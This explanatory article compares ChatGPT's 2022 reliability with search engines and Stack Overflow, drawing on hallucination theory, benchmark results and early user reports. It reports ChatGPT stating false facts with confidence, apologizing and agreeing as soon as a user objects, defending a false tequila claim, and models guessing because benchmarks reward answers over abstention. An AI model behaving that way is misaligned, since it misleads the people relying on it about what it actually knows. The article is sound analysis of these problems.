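# Were ChatGPT's answers less reliable than search engines and forums? The 2022 debate and the evidence since

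## What was being compared in late 2022

ChatGPT is a chat assistant, a program that replies to questions in written prose. It is built on a language model, which is software that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a passage plausibly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days people were asking it things they would otherwise have typed into Google or posted on a forum. Many preferred its answers. Critics replied that the answers were too often false, that nothing in the wording showed when they were false, and that a search engine or a question-and-answer site would have served the same person better. Much of the disagreement depends on how differently these sources work.

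### How each source turned a question into an answer

OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores replies, and adjusted ChatGPT over several rounds to produce replies that scored well.

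ChatGPT's training took place before the public began using it, and the program answered questions from what training had left in the model, without looking anything up. Such answers are called closed-book. They came without links and could not cover recent events. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times, put the end of the training text at late 2021. Mollman (2022), in *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week*, gave the example of someone asking whether it was snowing in New York, to which ChatGPT would likely reply that it could not browse the internet. ChatGPT sometimes declined to answer in this way, which is called abstention. OpenAI warned in its own list of limitations that at other times the program wrote plausible answers that were wrong.

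A search engine also does its main work in advance, but it stores pages. Google describes three stages in its guide for website owners. First, programs called crawlers follow links across the web and download what they find. Google then analyses the pages and stores them in an index, a very large database, though it doesn't include every page. When a user enters a query, Google finds matching pages in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device. In 2022 the user mostly got a list of links with advertisements around it. For some queries Google also showed a brief summary drawn from the top pages. Otherwise any answer was on a page written by someone else, which the user had to open and judge.

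The best-known forum for programmers is Stack Overflow, which held 15 million questions and 23 million answers by September 2017, according to *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). People post questions, often with code, and anyone may reply. Stack Overflow's *What should I do when someone answers my question?* explains that readers vote answers up or down and criticise them in comments, and that the asker may mark the one that best solved the problem as accepted. The asker can move or withdraw that mark at any time, and authors can edit their posts.

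Zhang and colleagues note that search engines commonly sent programmers to Stack Overflow. A programmer who googled a question in 2022 therefore often ended up reading a forum answer, perhaps one several years old, so the search engine and the forum were not really rivals.

### One question, three routes

A small case from December 2022 shows where an error could be discovered. In the comments under Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (2022), a programmer described wanting to know which version of Git had introduced the "force-with-lease" option. Developers use Git to keep successive versions of source code. When they send changes to a shared copy, the option lets them overwrite that copy without destroying work that others have added in the meantime.

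The programmer tried Google first and got "nothing useful", although the right answer was on the web. Git's release notes list the option among the new features of version 1.8.5, and a software user posting as xzar.vhanto... (2014) had mentioned the same version in passing eight years earlier, in *Support git push --force-with-lease option*. Either Google ranked such pages too low for that wording or the programmer overlooked them; the comment does not list the results. But the programmer could see that the search had failed and kept looking.

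ChatGPT replied clearly that the option was added in version 2.9, released in 2015. It was actually added in version 1.8.5, in 2013, and version 2.9 came out in 2016. The programmer had offered the exchange as proof that ChatGPT was better than Google at finding the right answer, so this was a missed error, a wrong answer that the reader takes to be right.

The error came to light only because the programmer had repeated it in public. Another commenter found no mention of the option in the 2.9 release notes and asked whether anyone had checked. Someone then searched Git's source code and traced the option to 1.8.5. All this happened on the same day. Another commenter asked ChatGPT the question and got 2.9 again, but when the commenter objected that the answer might be 1.8.5, ChatGPT apologized and fully agreed. Nobody tried objecting with a false version number, so the agreement proves little.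 The correction also didn't carry over to a new conversation, in which another reader asked the question and got 2.9 again.

Slashdot is a news discussion site, but its users happened to do what Stack Overflow is designed for. If somebody had posted "2.9" as an answer on Stack Overflow, the doubt about it would have appeared in a comment directly below. The author could have edited the answer, voters could have moved a better one above it, and the next person with the same question would have found the corrected page.

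### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who called ChatGPT or Google unreliable sometimes had different faults in mind. The simplest is a low share of right answers. This is easy to define for a chat assistant, which gives one reply that a marker can compare with the truth. It is harder for a search engine, which returns a page of links. Its score depends on whether one counts the top result, anything on the first page, or whatever the reader ends up believing.

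Sources also differ in calibration, the match between how sure they sound and how often they are right. Suppose one source answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and sounds certain every time. A reader who acts on every answer acts on 20 errors. Suppose another answers only 70 correctly but hedges on 25 of its 30 wrong answers. A reader who acts only on its 75 unhedged answers acts on 5 errors. The less accurate source does less damage, but it leaves more questions open. The Git reply was false, and its wording showed no doubt.

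The sources also differed in how easily readers could check their answers. A link shows who wrote a claim and when. ChatGPT gave no links, so readers had to search elsewhere to check what it said. How much this mattered depended on the question. A programmer can run a script to see whether it works, but can't tell whether a version number is correct just by reading it.

Reliability can also mean that errors get corrected over time. Forums are the best designed for this, but their record is patchy. Zhang and colleagues collected 52,177 Stack Overflow answers under which someone had left a comment with a word such as "deprecated" or "obsolete". In a manually checked sample, about three quarters of the answers really were out of date. Of the answers collected, 58.4% drew the comment within 24 hours of posting, which suggests that they were obsolete from the start. Only 20.5% of the obsolete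 answers were ever updated. The acceptance mark was little protection, since 44.1% of the answers in the collection had it. The warning comment does stay on the page for anyone who reads that far, but the study could not count answers whose faults nobody had noticed.

One such fault lasted nine years in a Stack Overflow answer posted in 2010. The answer's few lines of code, which turn a number of bytes into a readable size, received more than a thousand upvotes and were copied into thousands of places on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (Lundblad, 2019). Given 999,999 bytes, the code printed "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". All 22 answers to the question had this bug or a variant. Readers upvote answers they find useful, and few of them test edge cases.

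### The first month

- **30 November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview.
- **2 December.** Darrell Etherington, an editor at the technology site TechCrunch, wrote that it "should have Google scared", a remark quoted by Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*
- **5 December.** ChatGPT had passed a million users in five days, by the count of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Demand was so high that OpenAI stopped taking new sign-ups for a time. On the same day Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too few of them were correct, as Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022) reported.
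- **Later in December.** Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting that the company had similar technology but more to lose from its mistakes. According to the technology site BGR, Dean described Google as "moving more conservatively than a small startup". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself warned users against relying on ChatGPT "for anything important right now".
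- **21–22 December.** Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and Pichai had moved teams onto AI products, according to a New York Times story summarised in Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022).

Pichai's later account fits the caution expressed at that staff meeting. In a 2025 interview quoted in Goldman's (2025) *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, he said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot some months later, but that in 2022 it "still had a lot of issues".

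### The case for chat and the case against

People most liked getting an answer instead of a list of links. When Mollman's son came home asking for Bakugan, Mollman had no idea what it was. Google returned shopping ads, links that assumed some familiarity with the subject, and suggested questions such as what age Bakugan was suitable for. ChatGPT explained in one paragraph that it was an animated series with a line of toys. When Olson asked whether condensed or evaporated milk was better for pumpkin pie, ChatGPT explained how the choice would affect the sweetness, while Google mainly offered recipes to click through. A chat assistant could help people who didn't know the words they needed to get the best results from a search engine.

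ChatGPT's lack of advertisements also mattered. About 81% of the 2021 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, came from advertising, according to figures that Olson cites. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who ran Google's advertising business until 2018, told Olson that the aim of a results page is to get people to click on links, "ideally ads". Ramaswamy had by then co-founded a competing search company, so he had an interest in saying this. Google does not sell places in its ranking, but it does sell ads on the results page, so it had little commercial reason to settle a question before the user clicked on anything. Some Slashdot commenters complained that the ranked results had filled up with pages written to attract clicks. Others had no such trouble, and one estimated that the first result was the right one about 70% of the time. ChatGPT's freedom from advertising looked temporary even then,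 because Altman said in the first week that OpenAI would have to make money from it somehow.

Chat also allowed follow-up questions. In a sample conversation that OpenAI published at launch, a user pastes in faulty code with little explanation. The program asks what the code is meant to do and, after the user replies, suggests a likely cause. A search engine offers no comparable exchange, and a forum offers one only when a volunteer has the time. OpenAI conceded that its models usually guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking.

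Defenders of search could concede that the web was often inaccurate. One Slashdot commenter granted that Google's results contain plenty of wrong answers, but pointed out that readers can weigh the credibility of each page before acting on it. Carpenter similarly argues that Google avoids giving bad answers largely by leaving users to sift the material and draw their own conclusions. Someone who opens three or four results also learns whether they agree, while a single paragraph from ChatGPT hides any disagreement among the texts it draws on. Many searches are also not questions. Olson observes that a good share of Google's most frequent queries come from people looking for a particular website, such as Facebook, or for something to buy. ChatGPT gave no links, so it was of no use to them.

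The two cases overlap more than their authors acknowledged. ChatGPT condensed everything into one reply, which made it quick and pleasant to read but also meant that the programmer with the Git question saw nothing to be suspicious of. Whether the convenience justified the risk depended on how often the reply was wrong, and in December 2022 nobody knew. Olson could offer only a figure of 2 to 5 percent circulating on Twitter, and thought the true rate might be higher.

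In late 2022, the comparison was between a chat assistant without web access and a page of links, but the products have since merged. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) announced a version that searches the web and links to its sources. Google had begun placing AI-written answers above its search results some months earlier, according to The Independent's *OpenAI adds smarter web search function to ChatGPT*. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* reports that these answers, called AI Overviews, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 by Google's count. Google now also has an AI Mode, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Mode*, describes as splitting one question into many searches and writing a single reply with links.

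## Arguments from how language models are built

Critics in December 2022 had no measured error rate for ChatGPT, so they argued from how language models work. They predicted frequent errors, which later tests could count. They also argued that even a correct paragraph serves a searcher badly, a claim that counting errors cannot settle.

### Word patterns and missing sources

Chirag Shah, who studies information systems, and the linguist Emily Bender, both at the University of Washington, published the most thorough critique, *Situating Search* (2022), more than eight months before ChatGPT came out. Google researchers had proposed replacing lists of results with a program that answers questions as an expert would. Shah and Bender called this vision flawed both technically and in its idea of what searching is for.

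Shah and Bender argue that a language model can't learn what words refer to, because its training text contains only the forms of language. In their view, the model therefore has no store of information to put into words, and when it gets a sum or a date right, it has merely "happened to synthesize relevant strings" from its training text.

Bender (2024) later put this more bluntly in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, saying that a correct answer from a language model is correct "just by chance". That is fair if it means only that predicting words is not the same as aiming at truth, but misleading if it suggests that right answers are rare or random. Most texts that mention the capital of France name Paris, so a model that predicts text well will usually name it too.

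An early test supports this. In the first half of 2023, Peskoff and Stewart (2023), in *Credible Without Credit*, had ten experts, in fields from toxicology to ballroom dancing, write ten questions each and grade the answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a rival designed for search. The experts put 111 of the 200 answers in the top two of five grades for accuracy and 38 in the bottom two. The answers almost entirely lacked sources, and 89 of ChatGPT's 100 and 81 of YouChat's got the lowest possible mark for sourcing. One ChatGPT answer credited the American Thyroid Association with a recommendation it does not make. The figures are rough, because the experts were few, came from Peskoff and Stewart's own circle and applied different standards, but answers that were right only by luck would not have scored this well.

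Shah and Bender gave more weight to their objection about the purpose of searching, which would apply even to a program that never made mistakes. They imagine someone in the United States looking for the number of a 24-hour nurse advice line, who doesn't realise that the right number depends on their hospital or insurance plan. A page of search results shows the names of several hospitals and insurers, so the searcher at least has a chance of noticing. A language model would probably give one number for a service, perhaps an invented one, without identifying who can use it. According to the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), a friend of Bender's had a similar experience, waiting on hold for a long time before reaching a nurse who couldn't help because the friend had the wrong medical plan.

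Another of their examples is a tenant asking who can help prevent an eviction. On the web, the tenant can find government offices, charities and predatory firms. A reply that blends them hides their differences, so the tenant doesn't learn which to trust.

The objection is weaker for simple questions. Shah and Bender grant that a conversational program seems suited to direct look-ups, except where a confident mistake could injure someone, as when a patient on a strong painkiller asks how many drinks are safe. They applied the whole critique to ChatGPT two weeks after its launch in an opinion piece, *All-knowing machines are a fantasy*. The passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Why We Should Not Trust Chatbots As Sources of Information* (2022) include a similar concession that the question of the Canada goose's species name has one plain answer. Bender and Shah argue that people more often need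 to refine their question and find out who is answering it.

Search engines had begun to show the same fault. In 2021 Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with a snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender cite this as a question the system should have challenged. Their complaint therefore applies to any technology that gives a single authoritative answer.

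Many chat assistants now use retrieval, meaning they fetch documents, usually from the web, for the model to use in its answer. They can show links, which meets part of the objection. Bender replies that the summary may still add or omit things, that it discourages people from opening the links, and that it still presents the question as having one answer. Only experiments with readers can show how often people open the links.

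Bender also suggests that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and check it less. Over 100 questions, the better system makes 5 errors and the worse one makes 50. If readers check none of the better system's answers, they miss all 5 errors. The worse system does less damage only if its readers catch at least 46 of its 50 errors, which would take unusually careful readers. The claim is more plausible if a good reputation leads people to use the better system for more serious questions.

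### Speech without regard for truth

The best-known label for the case against ChatGPT comes from *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in Normal Tech on 6 December 2022. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech intended to persuade, without regard for truth. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT was the greatest bullshitter ever, because training makes language models plausible, not truthful. They asked it basic questions about information security and found most of the answers plausible but wrong, though they gave no count. Their main worry was that users can't tell when an answer is wrong unless they already know the right one.

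They nevertheless saw good uses for it. When ChatGPT points out a bug in a program, the programmer can usually confirm that the bug is there. It can also write fiction, where truth doesn't matter, and it can translate, because the web contains many pages in more than one language and so the training text includes translations to learn from. They were less sure about using it to write new code. A user can run the code to see whether it works but may not notice a security hole. They cited a study in which the coding assistant Copilot produced insecure code 40% of the time, though the study gave no comparable figure for human programmers.

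The argument does not fully support the label "bullshit". Frankfurt's definition requires an intention to persuade, and a system can predict words without one. ChatGPT's training also favored truth to some extent, because a trainer who spotted a falsehood when ranking replies would presumably have marked that reply down. OpenAI says training on such rankings substantially reduced untruthful output in earlier models. It also published a comparison in which a user asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, an older model, wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows only that ChatGPT could challenge a false premise, not that it usually did.

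Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a finding that seems to conflict with their title. When researchers had a language model judge whether its own proposed answers were right, it did far better than chance. In learning to sound plausible, the model had evidently picked up some information about what was true, which developers could try to use.

The two also expected models to become convincing as fast as they became accurate, making mistakes harder for even experts to spot. They expected the range of legitimate uses to stay narrow unless accuracy improved. And they thought it "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots every day to learn things or in place of search. They were too sceptical about this, given how many people now use Google's AI Overviews.

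### Databases and joined fragments

At the end of December 2022, the scientist and author Gary Marcus compared how search engines and language models store information in *Is ChatGPT Really a “Code Red” for Google Search?*. A traditional search engine is a database, and its operator can change one entry in the index without affecting the others. A language model learns relationships between pieces of text and uses them to predict more text. It can fail to preserve which pieces belong together, so it may combine familiar pieces into a false sentence.

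Marcus's own trial queries produced such mixtures, but the clearest case came from a friend with access to Neeva, a search engine that had added a language model. Neeva attributed to Marcus a forecast that AI would provide 90% of jobs within a few years. Marcus followed the link and found an article about a 2017 conference in Beijing, where he and the researcher Feiyue Wang had both spoken. Wang had made the forecast. The search had found a relevant article, but the language model still attributed Wang's words to Marcus, so retrieval alone does not prevent this kind of error.

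A database returns what somebody stored, whether or not it is true. Stack Overflow's database correctly returned the faulty code that the site displayed for nine years. Marcus's argument gives a reason to expect a particular kind of error from language models that a list of links does not introduce, but it doesn't establish which source is wrong more often.

Marcus also argued that updating a language model's information could take weeks or months of retraining, and noted that ChatGPT lacked current information about who owned Twitter. He called combinations of search and language models an interesting idea, but saw nothing yet that people could count on. Retrieval has since removed much of the disadvantage in updating.

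### Why OpenAI could not simply fix it

OpenAI acknowledged the problem in its launch announcement and gave three reasons why it was hard to fix.

- **No source of truth.** Nothing checked ChatGPT's replies against the facts while the reward model was scoring them, so a falsehood that trainers would not have noticed could score as well as a true statement.
- **The cost of caution.** Training the model to be more careful made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
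- **Misleading demonstrations.** The best reply depends on what the model has learned, but the trainers who wrote the sample conversations went by what they themselves knew. Suppose a trainer supplies an obscure date that the model never picked up. The model may then learn to produce dates whether or not it has them. A trainer who writes "I don't know" about something the model has learned teaches it to hold back a right answer.

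OpenAI added that ChatGPT was wordy partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because rewarding answers for looking thorough does not necessarily make them correct. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer, then give it correctly when the question was slightly reworded. Users therefore could not conclude from such a claim that the model lacked the answer.

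OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate its product's faults, so the list is good evidence about how models were trained in 2022. But the difficulties it describes are not necessarily permanent. For example, how many correct answers a cautious model withholds depends on how well it can separate the answers it has from those it would have to make up.

### Errors as a by-product of prediction

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or invented. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why hallucinations arise. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Their theorem concerns a model that has just finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, before trainers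 begin ranking its replies.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably produce true statements if it can't tell them from false ones. To make this exact, they divide a set of plausible statements into valid statements, V, and errors, E. They then set up a classification test in which the task is to label each statement valid or not. Half the statements in the test are valid, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

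Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem then puts a floor under the share of false statements that the model generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability of the statements that the model rates above the threshold and their total probability in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, the model could predict the training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down together.

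The factor of 2 comes from how much each mistake counts in the two tasks. False statements make up half of the classification test, so each has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model rates a false statement above the threshold, it generates that statement with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice that weight. The classifier can also make a mistake by rating a true statement below the threshold. The probability that the true statement should have had must then go to other statements, and if δ is small, nearly all of it goes to false statements that are also below the threshold. The term |V|/|E| accounts for the small probability that such true statements keep.

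To apply the formula, suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone whose date never appeared in its training text. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and nothing in the training text favors any of them, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about the false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Picking a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its output would not resemble text that states birthdays, and its δ would be 1.

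For arbitrary facts of this sort, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler rule. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The rule rests on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of items appearing only once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong. Unlike "right by chance", the rule is testable, because it predicts that errors will occur mostly in details that few texts mention. The Git version number that ChatGPT got wrong in December 2022 was probably such a detail.

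Models also make errors that rarity doesn't explain. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Models process text in chunks larger than letters, which makes letters harder to count. A related model that spells the word out before answering gets the correct number, 1. Models became notorious, too, for inventing books and articles, although the theory does not predict many errors about these because they are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, which is close to Marcus's argument.

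The theorem applies to calibrated models after pretraining, and later training can change them, so it does not show that chatbots must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of answers and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem also assumes training text without mistakes, so the mistakes in real text should lead to more hallucination. Its definition of a fact differs from the one in a 2024 forerunner by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. As *Innovation* (2026) notes, the earlier work did not separate truth from what was in the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

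### Why grading rewards a guess

If later training could teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why hallucinations persist. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a slightly higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

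Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which happens when p > L/(1 + L). Confidence t is the break-even point when t = L/(1 + L), which gives L = t/(1 − t).

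For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2; the *Nature* version has 3.) At 75% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. At 80% confidence it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and at 60% it is −0.6. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where any guess is worthwhile.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of the certain and hedging sources imagined earlier. On accuracy alone, the certain source leads by 80 to 70. If each wrong answer loses 3 points and hedged answers count as abstentions, the certain source scores 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 and the hedging source scores 70 − 5 × 3 = 55.

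Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer every question twice and abstain if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The check cut wrong answers by Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 28% of questions to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave about 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 3 points fewer right ones. The check lowered all four models' plain accuracy, a drawback of caution that OpenAI described in 2022. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the check raised all four scores.

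The experiment shows that whether a safer method looks like an improvement depends on how answers are scored. It does not show how much of models' guessing today comes from benchmarks, because nobody trained the same model under both kinds of grading. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want an answer to be, and that some errors do far more harm than others.

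### Closed-book accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can check the older arguments with benchmarks that count abstentions separately from errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. Both answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but o4-mini nearly always answered and was wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half and was wrong on 26%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of caution, because the models differed in other ways, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates.

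Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a harder test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At launch, frontier models scored only slightly above 0, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 79% of its answers right.

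The table applies the penalty of 3 to results from both tests. Some wrong-answer figures are approximate because they come from subtracting rounded scores. The two tests use different questions, so only rows from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |
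| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | −83 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | −13 |
| AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | −54 |
| AA-Omniscience, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | −5 |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | +43 |

A model that declined every question would score 0, so by this standard all but the last would have scored higher by doing that. Without the consistency check, all four models in the *Nature* experiment still scored below 0 even when the instructions stated a penalty of 3.

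The rise in scores over 2026 goes against any expectation that models which only predict words would stay unreliable on facts. Scores rose even though version 1.1 of the test lowered most models' results by dropping questions that had become too easy. The figures can't show whether a model understands what it writes, but Shah and Bender had also treated correct answers as a by-product, and correct answers have become common.

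The prediction that models would go on guessing has held up better. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57% of questions answered correctly, yet it gave wrong answers to about 37%. Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer in more than half of the cases where it lacked a right one. Guessing is avoidable, however. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis recorded in December. A low rate proves little by itself, because a model can achieve it by declining almost every question. In September, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a very small model.

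Neither test measures tone, so neither settles Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that errors would become harder to spot. Peskoff and Stewart's 2023 evidence is mixed. The answers they studied were so uniformly coherent that they thought non-experts would struggle to pick out the wrong ones, although more accurate answers did tend to be more coherent.

Both tests also measure what a model can answer from training alone, but many chat assistants now search the web first. Searching can supply rare facts that the model didn't learn in training. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing reliable.

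## What moderators and early users reported

In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, most evidence about its errors came from people describing what they had seen. Stack Overflow's moderators, volunteers elected by the site's users, had seen more than most. On 5 December 2022 they temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT, partly because of concerns about accuracy.

### Why Stack Overflow banned the answers

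Stratechery's *AI Homework* quotes Stack Overflow's announcement. The moderators wrote that ChatGPT's answers had "a high rate of being incorrect" but typically looked like they might be good. Anyone could produce one in seconds by pasting a question into ChatGPT. Many people posted these answers without the expertise or willingness to check them, and thousands appeared within days. Recognizing a wrong answer often required a detailed read by someone who knew the subject. The posts had "effectively swamped" the volunteers Stack Overflow relied on to do this checking.

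Stack Overflow rewards good answers with reputation points, which unlock powers such as editing and closing other people's posts. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), long-term contributors described newcomers using ChatGPT to earn these points quickly.

Removing posts one at a time was too slow, so the moderators decided to act against the people posting them. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* reported that the moderators threatened to sanction anyone they believed had used ChatGPT, even if the post would otherwise be acceptable.

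The moderators called the share of correct answers "too low" in their announcement, but they gave no error rate and didn't say how many answers they had checked or how often human posters were wrong. In December 2022 they had only their impressions to go on. Researchers later had experts grade ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions. Vice added the word "constantly" in its headline.

These early reports may have made ChatGPT seem less reliable than it was. Wrong answers attracted complaints, which could lead a moderator to recognise ChatGPT's style, while correct ones could pass as a person's work. The questions on Stack Overflow were also probably harder than what most people type into a search engine, because the site closes questions that repeat old ones. And many of the people posting ChatGPT's answers couldn't judge them, whereas a programmer who asks about their own code can run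 the reply at once.

### More answers than volunteers could check

The argument about volume would hold even if ChatGPT were as accurate as the average poster. Suppose the volunteers have time to check 1,000 answers a day. If people post 800 a day and 30% are wrong, the volunteers can check them all and remove the 240 wrong ones.

Suppose a site receives 800 answers a day, and ChatGPT users add 1,200 more. If 30% of each group are wrong, the site receives 600 wrong answers a day. The volunteers can't tell in advance which answers need checking, so if they have time to check half of them, they remove about 300 wrong answers and leave about 300 up.

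| Answers posted each day | Wrong | Checked | Wrong answers left up | Share of remaining answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 by people | 240 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| The same, plus 1,200 from ChatGPT, 30% wrong | 600 | 1,000 | 300 | 18% |
| The same, plus 1,200 from ChatGPT, 10% wrong | 360 | 1,000 | 180 | 10% |

In the last row, ChatGPT is wrong only a third as often as people, yet the site still gets worse for anyone who relies on it. The numbers are invented and calculated as if checkers never made mistakes. They also don't include the benefit of the 840 to 1,080 correct answers a day that ChatGPT's users would add. But readers could no longer assume that somebody had checked an answer.

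Before ChatGPT, writing a plausible answer usually took longer than checking one, which limited how far the volunteers could fall behind. Careless answers also tended to look careless. ChatGPT wrote fluently whether or not it was right, so each post took longer to judge. In the example, if checking an answer took 12 minutes instead of 6, the volunteers could check only half as many.

The ban is good evidence that unchecked ChatGPT answers were harming a site whose main advantage was that people checked the answers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether ChatGPT was wrong more often than the average person answering questions there.

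### Hobbes and tequila

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked ChatGPT about the philosopher Thomas Hobbes a few hours after its release. His daughter had to play Hobbes as a defense witness in a school history exercise, the "Trial of Napoleon". ChatGPT said Hobbes supported checks and balances. The answer sounded confident, gave supporting evidence and cited Hobbes's work, but Thompson points out that it was completely wrong. Hobbes wanted a monarch to hold absolute power. Thompson attributes the argument for dividing power to John Locke, a younger contemporary.

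Thompson suspects that ChatGPT mixed the two up because homework assignments on the web nearly always mention them together. This would be the kind of error Marcus described, where a model joins familiar pieces into a false sentence. A lack of sources can't explain the mistake, since many texts describe Hobbes's politics. With so many texts to find, a search engine would probably have served the student well. Any encyclopedia entry on Hobbes would have exposed the mistake, but a student who trusted ChatGPT's answer had no reason to check one.

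The AI safety researcher Thomas Woodside published a longer exchange with ChatGPT that began with a beet margarita. ChatGPT made a false claim about sugar in tequila and defended the claim when Woodside challenged it. Plain tequila contains practically no sugar, because distilling leaves the sugar behind.

In the Git exchange on Slashdot, by contrast, ChatGPT had apologized and agreed as soon as a commenter objected. Arguing with ChatGPT was therefore a poor way to test an answer, because whether it gave way or held firm did not show who was right.

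A commenter on Woodside's exchange then found that many web pages also call tequila sweet. This weakens the example as an argument for search engines, since someone who googled the question might have found the same mistake. Some difference remains, because "sweet" can describe a taste without implying that tequila contains sugar, and a reader who sees the word on a page can notice who wrote it and look for a nutrition label.

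The two conversations suggest different remedies. Consulting a reliable page should help a model that has mixed up two philosophers, but if the web itself is misleading, retrieval may return the same error and link to a source for it.

### A public list of errors

In early January 2023 people began adding examples like these to a public spreadsheet of language-model errors. Anyone could submit one through an online form, with a description and preferably a screenshot. Gary Marcus entered a test row on 5 January. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes with Marcus, then submitted 32 of the first 45 real entries, many of them passed on from colleagues or from Twitter.

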